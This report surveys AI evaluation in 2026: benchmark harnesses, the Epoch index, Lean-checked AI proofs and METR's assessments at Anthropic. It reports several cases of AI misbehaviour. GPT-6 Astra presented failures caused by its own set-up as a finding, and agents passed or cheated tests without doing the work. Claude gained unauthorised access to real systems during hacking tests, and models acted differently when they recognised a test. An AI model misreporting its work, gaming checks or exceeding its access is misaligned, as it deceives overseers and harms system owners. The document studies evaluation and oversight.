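The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. ARC Prize found that Astra's score on the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapter, Astra scored between 98% and 100% at all of those settings, and Constantin notes that it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. The better result also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

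The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers because it gives each model the same interface. The adapter is more useful for finding out what a model can do, since a customer or an attacker can use whatever set-up works best. An evaluator who had relied on the standard harness to look for dangerous abilities would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra by 37 points.

Systems other than the top model have also scored well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning team in the 2026 ARC Prize competition, where entries had to run offline, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

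### One scale for models from different years

If a hard test gives every older model zero and an easy one gives every newer model full marks, neither can compare the two groups. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks that overlap. Its formula is the logistic curve again, with an added slope for each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

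A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit all the known scores best. Here is a small example, with every slope set to 1 and the old test's difficulty set to 0:

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 50% | – | 0 |
| 2025 model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| 2026 model | – | 73% | 4 |

The 2025 model took both tests, so its scores put them on the same scale. Its 88% on the old test places it 2 units above that test's difficulty, and its 27% on the new test places it 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The new test's difficulty must therefore be 3. The 2026 model is 1 unit above that, at 4, so it is 4 units ahead of the 2024 model on the index, although the two never took the same test.

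This only works if some model scores in the middle range on both tests. If every model gets zero on the new test, the fit shows that the test is very difficult but not how difficult. The index therefore could not have predicted which model would first solve Zero Energy, however accurately it ranked the models.

#### How well did it anticipate recent models?

Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Epoch's rate, four points is a little over three months of progress, and METR's evaluation of Sol and the release of Astra were about three months apart. Astra's gain on the index was therefore ordinary, even though Sol had no successes on Zero Energy and Astra succeeded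 every time.

The trend was less accurate in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, had a score of 169 by then. The trend would have predicted a rise of two or three points over those two months, but the actual rise was five. A forecaster using the index would have got the general pace about right but underestimated the latest model.

Gaps of a few points are also hard to interpret because the scores change. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's breakdown but 166 in late October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it. GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 to 169. Because the calculation fits all models and benchmarks together, new results for one model can shift the others' scores. These revisions were about as large as the differences between the leading models.

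A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between subjects. Lee gave Astra a record 170 on Epoch's separate index for mathematics, but on the software engineering index Astra scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

#### What is a point worth?

A deeper objection is that the index's points have no meaningful unit. The zero and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for IQ, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of 80. More importantly, going from 150 to 160 may not be the same amount of improvement as going from 160 to 170.

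The equal spacing comes from assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, differing only in position and slope. Other curves could fit the data about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but widen some gaps and narrow others. In the example above, suppose the new test has a slope of 2 instead of 1. The 2025 model is then half a unit below the new test's difficulty and the 2026 model half a unit above, so the 2026 model's estimated ability falls from 4 to 3. Epoch's calculation estimates the slopes from data, but benchmarks on which most models score near 0% or 100% provide little data for estimating them.

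If many new tests favour skills that recent models happen to be good at, progress on the index may appear to speed up even if models are improving at a steady rate overall.

METR measures time horizons in hours, but a difference in hours doesn't necessarily measure how much better one model is than another. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, so if ability were proportional to hours, the improvement between those two versions would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe.

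The objection mostly doesn't change how the models rank. An evaluator can reasonably use the index to decide whether a new model is stronger than the last one, and therefore whether old test results still apply to it. The index is much weaker support for a claim that a model is a certain number of months from a dangerous ability.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch also tested high-scoring models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October version covered 11 tasks and six models. Epoch marked the results against a rubric based on what it expects of an employee, and a score of 100% means that it would be fine to hand the task to the model.

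The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models in which, again, none met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

The failures were partly due to poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the tested models, although its own set-up had caused them. A careless evaluator makes the same kind of mistake with a floor effect.

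Hong and colleagues think benchmarks differ from real work partly because test-writers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Epoch's tasks are closer to a real job because a model must gather context and use tools, as an employee would, but they take much more work to mark.

The finding that no model passed covers only the tasks left in the test, so it understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, the number of passes will stay near zero however good the models become.

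### Are sudden jumps real?

In Epoch's results, the best models met 65% of rubric items but completed no tasks well enough to be accepted, which can look like good progress or total failure. If a task has 20 rubric items and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% per item it would do so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Someone counting only perfect results would therefore see nothing for years and then a breakthrough, even though the item scores had been rising all along.

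Changing the harness can sharply raise a model's score even if the model hasn't improved. GPT-6 Astra went from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize changed what it could remember. If a news report compares an old model on one harness with a new model on another, the gap between their scores includes the effect of the harness as well as the difference between the models.

But these explanations don't account for everything. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months, on the same test and with the standard harness. On Zero Energy, AISI also saw models form hypotheses, design experiments and build or repair their own tools, which Zorz says AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This could be a new ability, although a harder range with no planted route also gives models more reason to behave this way.

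Most plausibly, the models improved quickly but fairly continuously, and all-or-nothing tests made that improvement look like a jump. Irregular's results support this, since Sol and Astra both scored well above zero and well below the maximum. No model between them was tested on Zero Energy, so a sharper break in ability remains possible.

An attacker who completes nine-tenths of a break-in is only slightly less skilled than one who completes all of it, but does far less harm. A pass-or-fail score may therefore be the right measure for a company defending its network, but it is a mistake to use one model's zero to forecast the next model's score. OpenAI rates both Astra models as meeting its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and AISI says its results support that rating. Yet AISI had no successes from the immediately preceding model to extrapolate from.

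Partial credit gives earlier warning, but it can overstate progress. Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% on a rubric doesn't mean 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items first. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. An evaluator who awards credit for each step of a hacking task faces the same problem if the last few steps are the hardest. Grouping tasks by difficulty, as Irregular does, helps only if the people rating the tasks can predict which ones will be hard for a new model.

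## Mathematical proofs that a simple program can check

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about waves that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1991. A small program then checked the proof. The program has no mathematical talent and applies the same fixed list of rules that it would apply to school algebra. As with the prime factors, checking the answer was far easier than finding it. The proof is the strongest counterexample to the claim that an assessor must be as capable as the model it assesses.

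### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other experts and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. The resulting proofs can be hard to check, even for experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who announced in 2013 a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof needed repairs, grew to more than 500 pages, and was not formally verified until November 2026.

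A formal proof leaves nothing out. It breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one mechanically. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it, dates its creation by Leonardo de Moura to 2013. This Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
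    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement: if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. The third line is the proof, which rewrites the equation three times:

| Rule | Equation after applying it |
|---|---|
| (start) | a + b = 2 × (m + n) |
| `ha`: a is 2 × m | 2 × m + b = 2 × (m + n) |
| `hb`: b is 2 × n | 2 × m + 2 × n = 2 × (m + n) |
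| `Nat.mul_add`: multiply out the bracket | 2 × m + 2 × n = 2 × m + 2 × n |

Both sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. If the statement had wrongly contained 2 × (m × n), the third rule would have had no bracket to multiply out, and Lean would have reported an error.

The command `rw` runs a helper program that writes out these steps in full. Lean's *kernel*, the small core that accepts or rejects the proof, checks the full version but doesn't have to find any steps itself. An error by the helper program or by the AI model that chose the steps won't get a bad proof accepted, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains a bad step.

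The kernel needs more time to check a longer proof, but it doesn't need to be more capable. In September 2026, a swarm of Anthropic's agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof was about 13 million lines long, far more than any person could check by hand. By November, Anthropic could produce a formal proof of the theorem in 30 hours.

A Lean file can look finished when it isn't. The author can mark a gap as "to be proved later", add the desired result as an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof), or use a shortcut that bypasses the kernel. A model that cheats on coding tests might try any of these, but they leave traces that another simple program can search for.

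### Local smoothing and the Fourier transform

When a ring of ripples moves inwards, it forms a tall peak at the centre, but only for a moment. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says roughly that waves in general can't stay extremely focused for long, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case.

*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension using a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The result also settles two other well-known problems in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture until 2025.

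OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and published both on 26 October. Checking the Lean version did not require following the argument, so a previous-generation model that knew nothing about the new equation could have run the checker as well as a specialist.

The second result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. MRI scanners and mobile phones compute it with a method from 1965, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI measured the computation by the number of gates in a circuit. Each gate multiplies two available values by any constants and adds the results.

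A related transform on four numbers shows where the savings come from. It has four outputs:

- a + b + c + d
- a − b + c − d
- a + b − c − d
- a − b − c + d

Computing the outputs separately takes three gates each, or 12 in all. A better circuit first computes a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d, then combines these in pairs, which takes eight gates in total.

On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the smallest circuit for computing the Fourier transform of N samples has about N times the square root of log N gates. For a million samples, the square root reduces the factor multiplying N from roughly 20 to roughly 4.5.

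The proof has two halves. A person could partly test one by building the smaller circuits and running them. The other is that no circuit can do substantially better, which testing could never establish because the claim covers circuits nobody has thought of. Lean checks both halves in the same way, so a formal proof can confirm that something doesn't exist, as long as the claim is precise enough to write down.

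Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof in about four hours on an Apple M1 Max, a computer chip from 2021. Ikesan found no unfinished proofs, no added axioms and no steps that bypassed the kernel. The check still relied on Lean's standard kernel, so it would not have exposed a bug in that kernel. An independently written checker could catch such a bug.

### One disproof that anyone can check, and one that took nine experts

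Some mathematical results are easy to check without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture was that no two inputs of such a map give the same output, however far apart they are.

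In July 2026, mathematicians working with Anthropic's Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions that breaks the rule:

F(x, y, z) = (
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two take a few more lines of arithmetic. Ordinary algebra software can do the remaining check, that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

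Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a map could have more than 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel. Tao called the check "extremely quick" but thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map. Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes a check that appeared the same day in Isabelle, a different proof checker.

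The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie in a plane. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, this means about one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

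Both results refute a famous conjecture, but no single example could have refuted Erdős's conjecture, because it is about the growth rate as n increases. The disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements of points, which the model built using advanced number theory that experts had not expected to matter here. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument.

That kind of checking is hard to scale up. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Nine experts for each problem would mean 3,348 assignments, many in narrow fields with few qualified people. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). It withdrew three manuscripts because of errors a day after the release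 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs.

Human reviewers miss errors in ordinary mathematics too. The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. It reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

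### Does the formal statement say what people think it says?

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2, might forget the word "positive". A model could then disprove the misstated version with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would accept the proof. Some of Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. For natural numbers, it defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

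The risk is greater when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, as happened with ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and that it then formalized each argument. An untrusted model can safely write the proof, because the kernel checks every step, but if it also writes the statement, it could state something easier than the intended theorem, by mistake or on purpose.

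In May 2026, Meta claimed in a paper that it had formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the work as riddled with errors. When a formalization passes the kernel, any remaining errors must be in the statements, the definitions or the added assumptions, so someone has to read those to find them.

Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading a proof. One paper in OpenAI's October release shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. That leaves little room for a mistake in the statement. For the release as a whole, though, no one had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems.

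With a tool called Comparator, someone writes the intended statement in a short challenge file, and the tool checks that the finished proof establishes exactly that statement. Ikesan tested this on the Fourier result by changing the square root (an exponent of 1/2) in the statement to an exponent of 1/3, and Comparator rejected the altered version. Similarly, in Lean's public benchmark, reviewers look over each new problem and Comparator verifies the solutions automatically.

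A formalization can also cover less than the paper does, and Lean checks only the part that has been formalized. The formalization of the Fourier result leaves out a consequence for multiplying polynomials. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes the machine-checked proofs of the local smoothing and Kakeya results as partial.

### A correct proof that few people understand

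Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, proved a weak version of a theorem in 2016 and always meant to return to the stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls trying GPT-5.5 on the problem and making little progress, about a month before OpenAI produced a proof. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it had a Lean formalization, but still needed time to understand it. This is a very clear example of an ability that an earlier model lacked and that people could confirm almost at once.

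OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organizing groups to make sense of the manuscripts.

Tao's article on the Jacobian counterexample shows what such work involves. A simple fact explains much of the surprising formula. A cubic polynomial with three factors can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, depending on which factor is set apart, so a map that multiplies the two parts together sends three different inputs to the same output. Tao then shows that a slice of this map is equivalent to the counterexample, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why one step works.

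Whether a result matters is a separate question. The Fourier result settles a theoretical question that had been open for decades, but it changes very little for engineers. Even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of about four or five on a million samples, and the theory ignores the time spent moving data, which dominates in practice. In the nine mathematicians' companion paper on unit distances, Thomas Bloom asks whether the proof taught people something new about the problem. He answers with "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory bears on such questions more than people had suspected.

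### How much other work has such a checker?

Software comes closest to mathematics. A complete specification of a sorting program requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. A model could write the program together with a formal proof that it meets both conditions, and an evaluator would only have to read the specification. If the evaluator forgot the second condition, the formal statement would again fail to match the intended one, and a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

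Few programs have specifications this complete. Nobody has written down everything that a web browser or a hospital's record system should do, and users discover many of the requirements only when something goes wrong. Automatic tests are easier to write and can be used instead, but they check only a sample of cases, and the agents METR evaluated found ways to pass them without doing the work.

Experiments are another way to check a model's work without matching its ability. A laboratory can measure how much charge a new battery material holds without understanding how the model came up with it. But experiments are slow, and chance affects their results. If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless materials, there is a 64% chance that it will pass at least one of 20 useless ones. The measurement may also miss what people care about, such as whether the battery still works after ten years.

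Many of the most important judgements about a new model have no checker. Nobody has written a formal statement that captures "this model will not deceive its users", let alone proved one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. In their own project, CRUX, frontier agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Results on METR's tasks that call for judgement also suggest this gap.

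These results are good evidence that the gap exists, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would take repeated measurements of both kinds of task, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that skills carry over from tasks that are easy to check to ones that are hard to check, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on the hard-to-check tasks.

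Todd's forecast is the more worrying one for people who have to assess new models. Experts can keep judging open-ended work as long as models stay weak at it. The CRUX reviewers could reject the agents' papers because they understood research better than the agents did. If models overtake experts at such work, the experts will have to judge papers better than their own without a kernel to check them.

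## Who can assess models before release: METR's work at Anthropic

Before releasing a model, a developer holds almost all the evidence about what the model can do. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon tests, has negotiated access to some of that evidence at Anthropic. In autumn 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a summary of its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.2.

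### When METR's own tests were not enough

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it drew on its knowledge of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

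By September, METR's own tests had become secondary evidence. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests itself.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 then cited METR's findings as consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR had based its conclusions largely on Anthropic's data.

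Later that month, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 using five tasks. One of its questions was whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model. Testing the finished model can't answer that, because the question is about how the company worked in the preceding months.

METR (2026) used the same mix of evidence to evaluate Mythos 5.2. It could send requests to the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API), and it again had a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It was less sure whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely.

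The main test result behind the first conclusion came from a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. This kind of test has no maximum score, so a better model can keep improving on the record. But the goal is fixed and the score is the training time, so a good result shows little about whether a model can choose a worthwhile research question.

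Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The observations in it date from 23 September, and METR published them 47 days later, on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. METR referred readers to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

### Low risk because of limited ability

For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report and did no testing. They could judge whether the argument was sound but could not independently check the facts.

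Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also argues that severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed across a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic left out of the public one, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

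An argument based on a model's limited ability has to be made again for every stronger model. It also requires an upper limit on what the model can do, and METR had already been unable to establish one for Mythos 5, even with its hardest tasks.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem for readers, because they would not normally know if a company had blocked a review. METR expects future work to have different terms.

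### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved far more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves for this assessment.

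Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the analysis, such as by assuming a different spread of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate depends on these choices because the index has no meaningful unit.

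The comparison also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before. Suppose its models now gain 19 points a year. If they used to gain 10, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but if the true earlier figure was 14, it is about 1.4 times as fast. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

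METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and the 80% figure is right, the other factors alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

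#### A threshold in the middle of the estimates

These numbers matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

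In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

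METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the public version of the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. The company had said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

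Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected when Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. An estimate of about two, with 1.3 and 3 both unsurprising, is too imprecise to settle the dispute because it can't show which side of two the company is on. An early warning would be more useful if the company had to respond once it could no longer rule out crossing the threshold.

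Access seems to have changed METR's view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

### How evidence from inside a company can mislead

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold, a much higher figure than METR's. Brinsa reports that METR treated this estimate as very loose evidence.

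Even if the employees were right, research would not be 12 times faster. If a project is half staff work and half waiting for training runs, making the staff work 12 times faster speeds up the whole project only about 1.8 times. Finishing extra experiments sooner also doesn't produce a better model if they reveal nothing useful.

METR had objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, from February 2026. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and was concerned about the framing of the questions. Its previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, including its own evaluations.

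Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions but has a different weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output.

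An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers are now writing code that wasn't worth writing before. Some of that code may be valuable, but the average line probably contributes less to research. (Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model.)

Interviews can explain why work has sped up, but they don't measure the speedup well. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be describing their own part of the company accurately. Interviewees also have a stake in how outsiders see their employer, and METR can't easily find people with the same knowledge but no such stake.

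Tests with human participants have a similar problem when they rely on guesses about what people could have done without the model. The Mythos 5.2 system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes two exercises with 16 participants or teams each. Thirteen in one exercise and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work from one of the biology exercises would have taken 15 working days to reproduce unaided, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time saved does not measure how useful the results were.

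### What readers of the November assessment could not see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing evidence mattered. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

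According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR saw but could not describe include important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks are a serious omission because they affect whether research will keep speeding up. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redacted evidence may therefore include reasons for doubt as well as alarm.

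Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion.

METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR is funded by donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to return, which is a harder conflict to avoid. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

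### Using Claude to test Claude

Most testing before a release still happens inside the company, and Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. The system card includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a discussion of the audit's possible blind spots, and Claude's review of the alignment assessment. The August risk report also includes a review by Claude. Such reviews may find gaps that people missed, but they aren't independent confirmation, because AI judges tend to favour their own work and share mistakes with related models.

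For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used AI to look for signs that the model had recognised a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice.

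Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it look better or worse.

AI models can also build part of a test, as in the replays of GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks, but METR's November update suggests that developers can't yet rely on them to design whole evaluations.

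#### A search that missed an incident

There is so much material that developers have little choice but to use AI to analyse it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while gathering material METR had requested, before METR had analysed anything. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

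Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed almost 400 years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that a search is reliable. A search that missed one incident in five at random would still have a 41% chance of finding all four. Testing it on a larger set of planted incidents would give a better estimate, as long as they resembled the real ones.

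### Models that only the company can use

Outsiders also fall behind because developers use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them at all. During this *internal deployment*, a model can help build its successor while the public still has the previous model. The August risk report, for example, covered an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

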